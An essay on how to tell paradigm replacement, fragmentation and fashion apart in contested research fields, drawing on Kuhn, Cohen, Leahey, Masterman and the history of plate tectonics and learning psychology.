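# Paradigm Replacement, Fragmentation and Fashion: How to Tell Them Apart in Contested Research Fields

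## Kuhn's account of how a science changes

Researchers in a young field often disagree about which problems deserve work, which methods to trust, and what a solution would look like. Each still has to choose whether to switch to a newer approach, wait for the dispute to settle, or keep working as before. The sensible choice depends on what is happening to the field as a whole.

A contested research field can change in three main ways. In a paradigm replacement, a new framework takes over an old one's problems and researchers. In fragmentation, a field splits permanently into groups that share few standards, rarely use each other's results and do not displace one another. In a fashion, an idea rises and falls in popularity mainly because people imitate each other or follow prestige and novelty, regardless of what problems it solves. All three can look like the same kind of dispute in the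 early years, so someone may wait forever for a winner in a fragmented field, or retrain for a fashion and end up with skills that nobody wants.

The best-known account of replacement comes from the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn had trained as a physicist, and in 1958 he began a year at a research centre full of social scientists. He noticed how often they argued about what counted as a legitimate problem or method. Physicists and astronomers seldom argued about such questions, though he doubted that they had firmer answers. He attributed this to their paradigms, the shared achievements, concepts, methods and standards that tell a research community which problems to work on and what counts as a solution.

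### Rival schools and the first paradigm

Kuhn's sequence starts with competing schools. One of them produces a first paradigm, and a period of "normal science" follows. Anomalies then build up into a crisis, which may end in a revolution, and normal science starts again under a new paradigm. One of his main cases, the change from phlogiston to oxygen in eighteenth-century chemistry, shows every stage from normal science onward.

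Kuhn places chemistry before Robert Boyle and Herman Boerhaave in the stage of schools, but he describes that stage in more detail for electricity. In the early 1700s, some experimenters considered attraction the basic electrical effect and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others considered attraction and repulsion equally basic, and a third group thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. Each school could explain its favourite effects but had trouble with the rest. Since writers could not take a common body of belief for granted, they had to start from the foundations every time, and they argued with rival schools as much as they studied nature. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists, but he doubts that their results added up to a science.

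A first paradigm arrives when one school does something impressive enough to win over most of the next generation. In electricity, this was Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but a theory can still become a paradigm if it looks better than its rivals on a few problems that people already find pressing and leaves plenty for others to do. The older schools then fade as some of their members convert and the profession stops reading the rest.

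### Normal science under phlogiston

By the middle of the eighteenth century, chemists worked with the theory that anything combustible contained a substance, phlogiston, which it gave off when it burned. They thought a metal was an elementary earth combined with phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. The theory also explained why air shrinks when something burns in a closed vessel, because the escaping phlogiston "spoiled" the air's elasticity.

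Normal science is problem-solving within a paradigm whose foundations are not in dispute. Researchers measure the facts considered revealing under the paradigm, improve the match between prediction and observation, and work out how the theory applies to new cases. Kuhn compares this to solving puzzles. Everyone assumes that a solution exists, so a failure discredits the researcher rather than the theory. In 1756 Joseph Black showed that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) differed consistently from ordinary air, and Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele later developed ways to tell gases apart. All four believed in phlogiston, and Scheele first made oxygen in experiments designed to remove phlogiston from heat.

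### Anomaly and crisis

An anomaly is a result or problem that the paradigm should be able to handle but persistently cannot. Phlogiston theory faced one because metals gain weight when roasted, although the theory said they were losing something. Chemists had long known this without much concern, since most things, such as wood, get lighter in a fire, and weight did not yet seem a reliable measure of the quantity of matter. The problem grew through ordinary progress elsewhere, as chemists used the balance more, learned to keep the gases that reactions give off, and concluded from Newton's theory of gravity that more weight must mean more matter. Even then they did not drop phlogiston, but suggested that it had negative weight or that particles of fire entered the metal as it left.

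Kuhn thinks this patience is normal and often right, because every paradigm always has unsolved discrepancies. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth), and people occasionally proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut found that the mathematics had been wrong and the law could stand. Kuhn concludes that there is probably no fully general answer to what makes an anomaly serious. It may matter that the anomaly touches an explicit basic assumption, blocks a practical application such as calendar reform, or has lasted too long.

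In a crisis, anomalies lead members of a community to doubt the paradigm itself. Kuhn's usual symptoms of a crisis are a growing number of versions of the paradigm, open discontent, a willingness to try anything, and a turn to philosophy and to debate over fundamentals. By the early 1770s, for example, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases. Kuhn also points out that research in a crisis looks much like research in the stage of competing schools, except that the disagreement covers a smaller and better-defined area. Because this difference is a matter of degree, an observer of a young field has some difficulty telling whether a quarrel about fundamentals means that a paradigm is breaking down or that there never was one.

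Not every crisis leads to a revolution. Sometimes researchers solve the problem within the old paradigm, and sometimes they shelve it for a later generation with better tools. A contest begins only if a new candidate paradigm appears. Kuhn argues that scientists do not give up a paradigm merely because it is failing, since without a replacement they would have no way of doing research. In a postscript dated 1969, he loosened this account somewhat, saying that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but is not strictly necessary, and that the trouble can come from a new law or instrument in a neighbouring specialty.

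### Revolution

By 1772 Antoine Lavoisier was convinced that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory and that burning bodies absorb part of the air, and he said so in a sealed note he left with the French Academy. In 1774 Priestley collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury. He first took it for nitrous oxide, and in 1775 for common air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier, studying the same gas, reported in 1775 that it was air in a purer state. By 1777 he had decided that the gas, now called oxygen, was a distinct one and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted. Lavoisier built a new theory of combustion on this conclusion. If burning means taking up oxygen, a roasted metal should get heavier.

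Priestley argued with some success that Lavoisier's early theory could not account for the many new gases. The burning of hydrogen also supported the phlogiston theory until chemists worked out the composition of water. Kuhn thinks most revolutions begin this way, with a new candidate paradigm that has solved only a few problems, and those imperfectly. Its first supporters are betting on what it will do later, sometimes for reasons that are more aesthetic than technical. If everyone judged strictly by problems solved so far, he says, the sciences would have very few major revolutions. He also concedes that people who follow such hunches often turn out to be wrong. This makes it hard to tell a revolution from a fashion early on, because in both, enthusiasm runs ahead of results.

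The rest of the profession is harder to win over. Most scientists want a new paradigm to solve some recognised problem that nothing else can, and to keep a large part of what the old paradigm could already do. Lavoisier's theory met both demands, and few of his contemporaries took more than a decade to agree that it fitted the observations better than the old theory, although neither fitted them exactly. Normal science then resumed with different puzzles. The winners of a revolution write the new textbooks, which portray earlier work as steps towards the present, and students stop reading the old books.

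### Exemplars and disciplinary matrices

In the 1962 text, Kuhn defines a paradigm as an achievement novel enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them all sorts of problems to solve. But he also used the word for theories, laws, instruments, standards and whole world views. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two different uses.

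The postscript to the 1970 second edition reduces these to two. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that students learn from and later work imitates. Lavoisier's use of the balance is a fair example. A student who has followed it through can tackle the next reaction without a written set of rules. A disciplinary matrix is the whole set of commitments a community shares. It includes formulas and laws that members use without argument (elements combine in constant proportions by weight), beliefs about what the world contains, values, and exemplars.

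Kuhn also changed his view of young fields in the postscript, where he held that the early schools have paradigms of their own. When a field matures, it gains a particular kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever researcher will succeed. So a "pre-paradigmatic" field, in which no school's achievements have yet won general acceptance, may still contain groups that know what they are doing.

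Kuhn also allowed for more disagreement within a paradigm than his first readers supposed. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists shared the laws of constant and multiple proportion and the use of combining weights, but they argued, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Their daily work did not depend on the answer. A loud dispute about foundations therefore does not show that normal science is absent. One has to check whether the disputed point affects how researchers work.

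### Incommensurability and lost explanations

Kuhn describes successive paradigms as incommensurable, meaning that their supporters lack a complete common measure for comparing them. The two sides disagree about which problems a theory must solve, and they use old words in new ways. They also see different things when they look at the same objects, in a sense that Kuhn admits he cannot spell out. Lavoisier, for example, saw a compound ore where Priestley saw an elementary earth.

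The change in which problems a field accepts is the easiest part to identify. Before Lavoisier, one accepted task of chemistry was to explain the qualities of substances, such as why some are acidic, metallic or combustible. Chemists did this with some success using a small number of "principles", including phlogiston. Lavoisier's reform eventually eliminated the principles, and chemistry lost its explanation of why metals are so alike. No new explanation replaced it. Chemists changed their standards, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault a theory for leaving such qualities unexplained. They took up the question again in the twentieth century and found some answers.

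Counting solved problems cannot settle a contest between paradigms because the two sides disagree about which problems count. Critics concluded that Kuhn had made science irrational. Kuhn replied that persuasion is not proof but still depends on good reasons, and in the postscript he compared the two sides to speakers of different languages who can learn to translate. Even on this milder reading, mutual incomprehension is weak evidence of a revolution, because two camps that talk past each other may represent an old paradigm and its successor, or may go on ignoring each other for decades.

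### The social sciences

Kuhn called it an open question which parts of social science had acquired universally accepted paradigms, though he is easily misremembered as having declared the social sciences pre-paradigmatic. He thought some parts might be going through the transition as he wrote. One sign he looked for was a shift in publishing from books that any educated person can follow to short articles for colleagues who already know the background.

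He did see differences in how the work is organised. Social scientists often justify a research problem by its social importance, as with racial discrimination or the business cycle, whereas natural scientists can pick problems they expect to solve. Social science students read original works that offer competing solutions and have to judge between them, while physics students rely on textbooks until they begin their own research. Kuhn expected natural scientists to solve problems faster because of these differences, including their insulation from outside demands. He did not claim that they were more talented.

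Kuhn had little patience with the argument over whether psychology is "really" a science. He thought researchers stop worrying about whether their field is a science when they agree about its past and present accomplishments, and that no definition will end the worry sooner. He noted that economists argued less about whether their field was a science than other social scientists did, and suspected this was because they agreed about economics.

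### What the account leaves out

Kuhn drew his evidence only from the physical sciences, partly to keep the book coherent and partly because he knew them best. In those sciences, rival schools are rare after the early period, and one side usually wins quickly. He grants that two paradigms can coexist peacefully, but thinks this is uncommon. Under his 1962 account, a field that stays divided can therefore hardly be anything but immature. Late in his career, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, he moved from a historical philosophy of science to an evolutionary one, in which fields divide somewhat as species do. He says little about fashion beyond remarking that scientists, unlike people in many other creative fields, do not prize novelty for its own sake.

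Kuhn's examples have also drawn criticism. In the 1992 article *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, the psychologist Leahey found them sketchy and thought Kuhn had shaped them to fit his model. Leahey preferred to add formal tests that later historians had proposed for identifying a revolution.

Kuhn gives no procedure for measuring anything, and for diagnosis that is the larger gap. He sets no threshold at which an anomaly becomes a crisis, and he doesn't say what share of scientists must convert to make a revolution. He admitted that his original definition was circular, since it defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. In the postscript he proposed identifying the community first, from the conferences its members attend, the drafts they exchange and the papers they cite, and then asking what they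 share. He assumed that sociologists would work out the techniques. He guessed that a typical community would have about a hundred members, and that a revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people. He had also suggested in 1962 that a shift in the literature researchers cite might indicate a revolution, but he did not test the idea himself.

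## What counts as a scientific revolution

Scientists have applied the word "revolution" to almost any popular new idea. In the mid-1980s two historians of science, I. Bernard Cohen and Roy Porter, proposed criteria that a claimed revolution can fail to meet. Leahey later combined these criteria with Kuhn's account to examine psychology.

### Cohen's stages and tests

Cohen (1985), in *Revolution in Science*, divides a revolution into four stages:

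1. A scientist or group works out a radically new solution, theory, framework or method.
2. They write it down privately, in a notebook, diary or draft.
3. They circulate it, first informally and then in talks and print. Cohen calls this the revolution on paper.
4. Most scientists in the field come to accept it.

The philosopher Ian Hacking, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1986, objected that these stages are not specific to revolutions. Someone who invents a better mousetrap also has an idea, makes a sketch, tests a prototype and finds customers. The stages can show how far an idea has got, and they rule out one that never won many people over, but they don't distinguish a revolution from an ordinary success.

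Cohen's four tests are more demanding, and each relies on a different kind of witness:

1. Contemporary testimony: scientists who lived through the change described it as revolutionary.
2. Later documents: textbooks, treatises and articles in the field treat it as a revolution.
3. Historians' judgement: competent historians of the field agree.
4. Opinion of working scientists: people in the field today still think so.

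The chemical revolution passes all four. Lavoisier himself wrote that chemistry was undergoing a revolution, and later chemists and historians have agreed with him.

According to Leahey, Cohen refused to count an event as a revolution unless people who lived through it saw it as one. Later textbooks, histories and scientific folklore could support a claim but never establish one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes that this rule stops historians from crediting a revolution to people who had no idea they were making one. These later sources rule out the opposite case, in which people announced a revolution that had little effect. Hacking adds a reason that comes from Cohen's approach to history. Scientists have talked about revolutions in their fields for some three centuries, and Cohen wanted that usage to fix the word's meaning, much as precedent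 fixes the common law.

Hacking thinks this is the wrong way round. To argue that Quebec had a "quiet revolution", one would point out that its birth rate fell from almost the highest in the world to almost the lowest in a single generation, not that witnesses used the word. He also gives two scientific cases that the tests handle badly. Around the 1790s, as teaching hospitals and clinics developed, physicians stopped thinking of illness mainly as an imbalance of fluids and began to locate diseases in particular organs. Xavier Bichat, a leading figure in this change, seems never to have called it a revolution, so it fails Cohen's tests although it looks as deep as Lavoisier's. In 1810 Humphry Davy showed that chlorine is an element, which refuted Lavoisier's belief that every acid contains oxygen. A new professor of chemistry at Harvard praised this in 1817 as the second revolution in chemistry.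 Chemists and historians no longer call it one, and Cohen's tests don't explain why they changed their minds.

Cohen himself made an exception for periods before the seventeenth century, when people did not use "revolution" in its modern sense. For these he asked whether the practices, techniques and theories of a science had substantially changed. He concluded that Copernicus had not made a revolution, because astronomy changed little until Kepler and Galileo did their work around 1610. This standard seems better for later periods too, with testimony as part of the evidence of change. It is also easier to use in an ongoing dispute, when the later textbooks, historians and scientists do not exist yet and an observer can only consult the participants and see how they work.

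### Porter's requirements and Leahey's five questions

Porter, in a 1986 essay that Leahey quotes, based his requirements on political revolutions. A scientific revolution must overthrow an entrenched orthodoxy against resistance and establish a new order with a visible break from the old one. It must also be large, fast and international. At some stage people must become aware that it is under way, and Porter called the idea of a silent or unconscious revolution "next door to nonsense".

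Leahey's five questions draw on all three models:

1. Was there an old regime of normal science, with an entrenched orthodoxy to overthrow?
2. Was the existing paradigm in difficulty because of empirical anomalies that demanded a radically new view?
3. Was there a brief, intense struggle between the old side and the new, with a visible break between them?
4. Was the change international?
5. Did a new paradigm take over?

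The question about anomalies comes from Kuhn and the one about international reach from Porter. Cohen mainly influenced Leahey's method, which is to answer each question by looking first at how psychologists of the time perceived events.

Breaking a claim of revolution into separate questions makes it easier to see where the claim fails. If there was no orthodoxy to overthrow, the supposed revolution may be a field's first paradigm, or just another competing school. If no new paradigm took over, the challengers may have formed a separate group or been popular for a few years. Leahey used these questions to reject both of psychology's famous revolutions, the behaviourist and the cognitive.

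The questions are awkward to apply to a young field, as Leahey found. He could not distinguish psychology's later documents from the opinion of its present scientists because too little time had passed, and most historians of psychology were psychologists themselves. The same few people can supply nearly all the testimony, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Witnesses who have read Kuhn

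Since 1962, some scientists may also have come to believe they were living through a revolution because they had read Kuhn's book. James Jenkins, who ran a research centre on learning at the University of Minnesota when some psychologists began to speak of a revolution, recalled that everybody there carried a copy around. Leahey thinks the book created the sense of revolution.

Geologists did something similar. Iseda's *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* describes how the geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson declared in 1963 that earth science was "ripe for a major scientific revolution". Wilson later admitted that he had taken the idea from Kuhn, and he and other geologists used Kuhn's terms freely. Wilson thought a revolution was essentially a change in ideas and had little to do with better data. His colleague Allan Cox thought it was the sudden acceptance of a theory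 because of new data and compelling arguments. Both men called the same events a Kuhnian revolution, so the label alone gives little information about what they had seen.

Testimony from before 1962 doesn't have this problem. In 1928 R. T. Chamberlin, an opponent of continental drift, complained that accepting it would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again. He wrote before Kuhn and had no wish to flatter the other side, so his complaint is better evidence than Wilson's announcement that the theory threatened an established order. Researchers' actions are also informative, especially when they go against the researchers' own interests, such as giving up a position they have defended in print.

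### Slow, quiet and local changes

Porter dismissed long revolutions as "terminological abuses". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brad Wray sees no reason why a revolution has to be abrupt, but he thinks the change must be thorough and must happen to a community, not just to individuals. The acceptance of the Big Bang theory in cosmology may be an example of such a gradual revolution. *In Search of Outstanding Research Advances* (2020) reports that Werner Marx and Lutz Bornmann, who study science through publication data, found a slow, piecemeal paradigm shift there rather than a single revolution.

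How fast a change seems also depends on the period considered. Henry Small, a pioneer of citation mapping, proposed in a 2003 article that normal and revolutionary science are two ends of a continuum of rates of change. Pendlebury (2013), in *Paper on scientometrics*, cites Small's remark that a specialty can seem to evolve gradually over a short period and still look revolutionary over a longer one. A claim about speed therefore needs dates. Speed matters to someone planning a career, because a change that takes forty years leaves time to adapt, but a slow change may replace the old framework as completely as a fast one.

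The awareness requirement has its own difficult cases. In 1900 Max Planck derived a law for the radiation of hot bodies, and over the next twenty-five years his result became a pillar of quantum theory, but it is hard to show that he saw himself as a revolutionary at the time. Some historians make similar claims about Gregor Mendel and genetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that many people would therefore treat revolution as a retrospective judgement, like the judgement that a new species has formed. It also raises the objection that, if nobody revolted, the change could be called evolution instead. Porter's version handles these cases better than Cohen's because it requires awareness only at some stage. Even if Planck did not notice a revolution, the young Einstein described his own paper on light quanta to a friend as "very revolutionary".

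How large and how international a revolution must be depends on the community in question. Kuhn thought a tiny subspecialty could have a revolution that neighbouring fields would mistake for ordinary growth. Porter's requirement that a revolution be grand in scale would exclude most such cases. International reach is a useful check against mistaking a local trend for a change in the science, but an orthodoxy confined to one country could hardly have been overthrown anywhere else.

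### Replaced or better

Leahey's questions don't cover whether the new paradigm is true, or even an improvement. This omission is sensible because a community can adopt a worse framework or reject a better one. What researchers work on, teach and cite shows whether a paradigm has been replaced, but judging whether the new one is better requires comparing what the two can predict and explain, including anything lost in the change.

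The philosopher Karl Popper combined the two questions by requiring a progressive new theory both to contradict its predecessor and to explain all of its predecessor's success. Kuhn thought real revolutions rarely meet the second condition, and philosophers now call the lost explanations "Kuhn loss". One example is chemistry's account of why metals are alike. Lavoisier's theory of acids also shows why the two questions need separate answers, because it was part of the system that replaced phlogiston but was wrong.

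### Plate tectonics

According to plate tectonics, the earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that carry the continents as they move. Hacking thought that no other change fitted Cohen's tests better, because scientists had hailed no other so unambiguously as a revolution. Even so, Xavier Le Pichon, one of the geophysicists who developed the theory, wrote in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2013) that when someone proposes a new paradigm, one of the hardest questions scientists face is whether it is a revolution or a passing revolt.

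Iseda gives the standard history. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. His evidence included the matching coastlines, rocks and fossils of Africa and South America, and traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now warm. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because the forces he proposed were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. By the 1940s the idea had few supporters.

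In the 1950s, researchers learned to read the past direction of the earth's magnetic field from old rocks. S. K. Runcorn's group in Newcastle set out to show that the north pole had moved while the continents stayed still. They found that European and American rocks gave consistently different paths for the pole, and that the difference would disappear if the two continents had once been joined. Runcorn accepted that the continents had moved, but most geologists did not know the method well and were not persuaded.

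Surveys of the ocean floor then found a 60,000-kilometre system of ridges and no sediment older than about the mid-Cretaceous. In 1960 Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. Three years later Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed a test. The earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so the spreading floor should bear stripes of alternating magnetism. Later researchers looked for the same pattern on both sides of a ridge, and in April 1966 Walter Pitman presented a remarkably symmetrical profile from the Pacific. In November Lynn Sykes confirmed that faults between the ridges moved as Wilson had predicted. Most American geologists still believed in fixed continents that winter, but by the following spring opinion was shifting rapidly towards continental drift.

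For plate tectonics, the answer to three of Leahey's questions is clearly yes. The field went through a struggle with a visible break in 1966–67, groups in several countries took part in the work, and the new theory has been orthodox ever since.

The other two answers are disputed. The geologist Anthony Hallam saw a single "stabilist" orthodoxy before the change. The philosopher Henry Frankel saw three competing programmes, two of them without drifting continents, although his critics reply that those two were not really in conflict. Accounts also differ on whether there was a crisis. Hacking reports no marked sense of one in geology, whereas *From crisis to normal science, and back again*, a chapter on the geologist Warren Hamilton, describes the fixed-continent paradigm as facing more and more difficulties around mid-century. If the model case leaves these two questions unsettled, a claim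 of revolution in another field should not be rejected just because there was no crisis, but it should be rejected if there was no new paradigm.

Geologists' general standards of good work also changed less than Kuhn's theory would suggest. The philosopher Michael Ruse found that geologists both before and after the change valued hypotheses that explain facts in many different areas. Iseda reviews the arguments for a radical break in method and finds none of them convincing.

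There is strong evidence that plate tectonics was also a better theory. The stripes on the sea floor implied a timetable of magnetic reversals, two quite different methods gave the same timetable, and believers in fixed continents could not explain the match. But the historian Homer LeGrand points out that a rival theory, in which the earth is expanding, could explain Pitman's profile about as well. He thinks it lost partly because its supporters were few, lacked authority and were inactive in the crucial years. Both accounts can be right, because the evidence can justify giving up fixed continents while social factors help decide which theory of moving continents benefits. Wegener, by contrast, was right that the continents had moved, but for half a century his theory did not replace the belief that they were fixed.

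### What replacement looks like in publication data

Marx and Bornmann (2013), in *The emergence of plate tectonics and the Kuhnian model of paradigm shift*, traced the shift to plate tectonics through citations. They chose 52 key publications from reviews of the theory's history and used the program HistCite to map which cited which. Marx (2011), in *Bibliometrics in the History and Philosophy of Science*, had already presented the network at a summer school. The network begins with a geology book from 1883 and contains 113 links, about two per publication.

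The network has several strands that developed separately. Wegener and other forerunners had many kinds of evidence but no convincing mechanism. Later papers discussed currents in the earth's mantle, and others reported ambiguous magnetic data, measurements of heat flow and the first magnetic stripes. Hess's proposal and the Vine–Matthews hypothesis brought these strands together, and independent confirmation followed. Wegener's 1915 book has 575 citations in the database but only seven from the other key publications, so citations alone would suggest that it had little direct influence on them.

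Such figures need some caution, because old references contain many errors. Marx found that 177 of the 216 citations to one physics paper from 1933 were incorrect. HistCite also records no citations for several of the early geology papers, which may reflect gaps in the database more than a lack of influence.

Marx concluded from this case and the one in cosmology that there had been "a final breakthrough but no real Kuhnian revolution". Yet the abstract of the 2013 article calls the change in geology one of the most important scientific revolutions. The network fits both descriptions, because the ideas accumulated over decades but the profession changed its mind within about a year. Citation links between key papers mostly show the accumulation.

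Marx and Bornmann explain the long delay with the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's remark about happy families. A new paradigm succeeds only if it meets every one of several requirements, such as confirmation by independent data and methods. In *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011), they attribute Wegener's early failure to his lack of a plausible mechanism. But as the philosopher Rachel Laudan has pointed out, geologists accepted plate tectonics while the force that moves the plates was still unknown. She thinks its successful new predictions persuaded them. If she is right, a mechanism was not strictly required, and a list of requirements drawn up afterward may include some that the successful paradigm never met.

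*The Breakup and Dispersion of a New Conceptual "Continent"* (Stewart, Hagstrom and Small, 1981) describes what happened to research on plate tectonics after the theory was accepted. The study used co-citation analysis, which groups papers by how often later papers cite them together, and found a cluster of plate tectonics papers in 1970. In 1973 and 1975 the cluster was dispersing as researchers applied the theory to other subjects, such as the geology of continents, and new clusters had formed around topics such as volcanic "hot spots".

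*A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) notes that studies of citation networks often identify a paradigm shift by a new cluster or a decisive move in the centre of attention. The plate tectonics cluster had broken up by 1975 because the theory had become useful in so many areas, but by that standard the breakup would look like a decline after the theory's triumph in 1970. A fashion would also produce a cluster that forms and then disperses, so telling the two apart requires checking whether researchers still use the idea in new work.

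Neither study follows the losing side. Marx and Bornmann selected their papers from accounts of how plate tectonics came to be accepted, and the 1970 cluster could have looked much the same if many geologists had kept believing in fixed continents and cited only each other. Historians, however, found only a few geologists still pursuing other models after 1967.

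## What counts as fragmentation

If a large group of geologists had kept believing in fixed continents after 1967, with their own journals and students, geology would have split instead of changing its paradigm. But a split is not always fragmentation, since researchers may disagree because their field has no paradigm yet or because it has several, and they may only seem to disagree when they have moved on to different subjects. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask what the groups dispute, whether they work on the same problems, and whether one group's success would count against another.

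| Condition | What the groups dispute | Do they share problems? | Would one group's success count against another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival schools before any paradigm | Almost everything, including which facts are basic | Mostly | Yes, and a big enough success ends the contest |
| Several established paradigms | Which approach works best where they overlap | In part | Yes, in the overlap |
| Specialisation | Little, apart from where one subject ends and the next begins | Rarely | No |
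| Fragmentation | Definitions and standards, often without arguing directly | Yes, at least in name | It should, but the other groups can ignore it |

A field is fragmented when its groups claim to study the same thing but no group's findings make much difference to the others.

### No paradigm or too many

In 1962 Kuhn treated a field with no paradigm and a field with too many as much the same. Margaret Masterman objected to this in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, her chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). She thought a science starts with a trick or technique that works, together with the insight that it applies to the subject. A full theory usually comes much later.

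In what Masterman called non-paradigm science, nobody has such a technique. People collect whatever facts are easy to get and interpret them in different ways. She thought this was barely distinguishable from philosophy.

In multiple-paradigm science, several groups each do normal science with their own technique. Masterman thought that psychology, the social sciences and the information sciences were in this state. Each technique covers much less than people intuitively think the subject includes, and the techniques define the subject in conflicting ways. For example, two groups might each have a reliable test of memory and find that the tests disagree. Each group therefore makes local progress, but the field as a whole makes none in the long run, and people keep arguing about fundamentals. This ends when someone invents a deeper, though cruder, paradigm that absorbs the others or makes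 them collapse.

Her third type, dual-paradigm science, is the crisis just before a revolution, when two paradigms compete for one field, as phlogiston and oxygen did.

To apply Masterman's distinction, an observer checks whether any group in a divided field is solving puzzles with an agreed method. But she conceded that observers can tell a new line of research from a whole new science only in hindsight, after several lines have converged. Her category of multiple-paradigm science also includes both groups that compete and groups that ignore each other.

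### Traditions that answer each other

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan described fields in which several research traditions can compete for decades. A research tradition, in his sense, is a long-lived family of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. Theories within a single tradition can contradict each other.

The assumptions can also change as the tradition develops. *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan* (Gholson and Barker, 1985) gives the example of Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton, who plainly belonged to one line of thought. Historians have not found a single core principle that all four accepted, although any two of them shared at least one.

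Gholson and Barker's main case is the psychology of learning, where two traditions coexisted from about 1930. Conditioning theorists held that animals learn by linking particular stimuli to particular responses. Cognitive theorists, including the Gestalt psychologists, held that animals learn by testing rules or hypotheses.

The two sides argued over an experiment in which an animal learns to choose a circle 15 cm wide over one 10 cm wide. When it then has to choose between the 15 cm circle and a new one of 20 cm, it nearly always chooses the new one. Gestalt psychologists concluded that the animal had learned to choose the larger circle, and that this refuted conditioning theory. In 1937 Kenneth Spence showed that conditioning theory could predict the result if what an animal learned about one size carried over to similar sizes. His version also predicted that the preference for the larger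 circle would disappear if the choice was between 20 cm and 25 cm, whereas Gestalt theory predicted that it would persist. The experiments favoured Spence, although later analyses gave his predictions only broad support.

The two traditions disagreed about what learning is but agreed on how to tell which circle an animal had chosen, so a result from one side could count against the other and change minds. Around 1960, leading conditioning theorists moved towards the cognitive tradition, partly because their own careful experiments suggested that people can learn in a single step and not only by gradual strengthening. A field like this is divided, but calling it fragmented would be misleading.

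### New specialties as new species

Kuhn came to see specialisation as a normal result of progress. In *The Road Since Structure*, his 1990 address to the Philosophy of Science Association, he observed that a revolution usually leaves more fields than before. Some new specialties split off from a parent field, as many sciences once did from philosophy and medicine. Others, such as physical chemistry and molecular biology, start where two older fields overlap. These seldom merge with either parent, though people often welcome them as a reunification of the sciences. They acquire their own journals and professional societies, and often their own university departments.

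Kuhn compared this process to the formation of species. Just as members of a species breed only with each other, members of a specialty communicate fully only with each other. Their lexicon, the set of terms they use to sort the world into kinds, isolates them from other specialties. They can learn a neighbouring lexicon as they would a foreign language, but they cannot translate everything between the two. Kuhn added that new specialties, like new species, are hard to identify until some time after they have formed.

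The philosopher Brad Wray's example of virology shows why fragmentation differs from replacement. Some bacteriologists and biochemists realised that certain disease agents were neither bacteria nor toxins, and built a separate field to study them. Bacteriology lost part of its subject matter but carried on. A success in virology does not count against bacteriology, because the two fields answer different questions.

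Specialists may therefore ignore each other for good reasons. An observer who finds two groups with separate journals and vocabularies still has to ask whether they are trying to solve the same problem. This question also applies to the division between AI safety and AI ethics.

### Why fragmentation can last

The British sociologist Richard Whitley classified sciences by how researchers organise their work, using two dimensions that Engwall (1995) describes in *Management research*. Task uncertainty is high when researchers cannot predict what their work will produce or agree on what it means. Mutual dependence is high when they need each other's results, equipment or approval to make an accepted contribution. Whitley called a field with high uncertainty and low dependence a "fragmented adhocracy" and put management research in this category.

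His scheme suggests why such a field may stay divided. Researchers in a fragmented adhocracy who disagree about a measurement can choose another measure, publish for a different audience and leave the disagreement unresolved. In a field with high dependence, they would have to settle it before they could build on the measurement.

The rival schools of early electrical research were not fragmented in this sense, because they paid attention to each other. Open hostility between two groups can be a better sign for a field than silence, because people rarely bother to refute work that doesn't affect their own.

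### Failure or pluralism

Critics of fragmentation mainly object that it wastes effort. If groups define their terms differently, their results are hard to combine, and authors have to defend their starting points in every paper. One phenomenon may also end up with several names, a complaint psychologists make about the growing number of constructs in their field.

Gholson and Barker describe a small example from learning research. Around 1950 Harry Harlow gave monkeys long series of short problems and identified four recurring patterns of response, which he called error factors, that seemed to get in the way of learning. Other researchers adopted the idea, but almost every article produced a different list, and most items were unrelated to those on earlier lists. By the late 1950s the area was close to chaos. Marvin Levine then redefined the patterns so that everyone could measure them the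 same way, and supplied a quantitative theory to go with the measurements. The confusion was serious but lasted only about ten years. A growing list of terms is therefore weak evidence of lasting fragmentation unless attempts at a common measure have also failed.

Pluralists reply that a field can need several approaches. Kuhn argued, with some reluctance, that scientists must narrow their expertise to gain more powerful tools. He thought the unity of knowledge might be unattainable in principle, and that pursuing it energetically could slow the growth of knowledge. Specialists with different vocabularies can together solve puzzles about a wider range of phenomena than they could with a single vocabulary.

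Spear (2007), in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties*, recounts a similar argument about psychology by the psychologist Sigmund Koch. Koch did not expect psychology ever to become a single coherent science and suggested calling it "the psychological studies". He attributed its divisions to the complexity of the subject, which people can define and study in many ways, rather than to immaturity that the field would outgrow. Spear adds that those who worry about psychology's disunity probably overestimate how unified other disciplines are.

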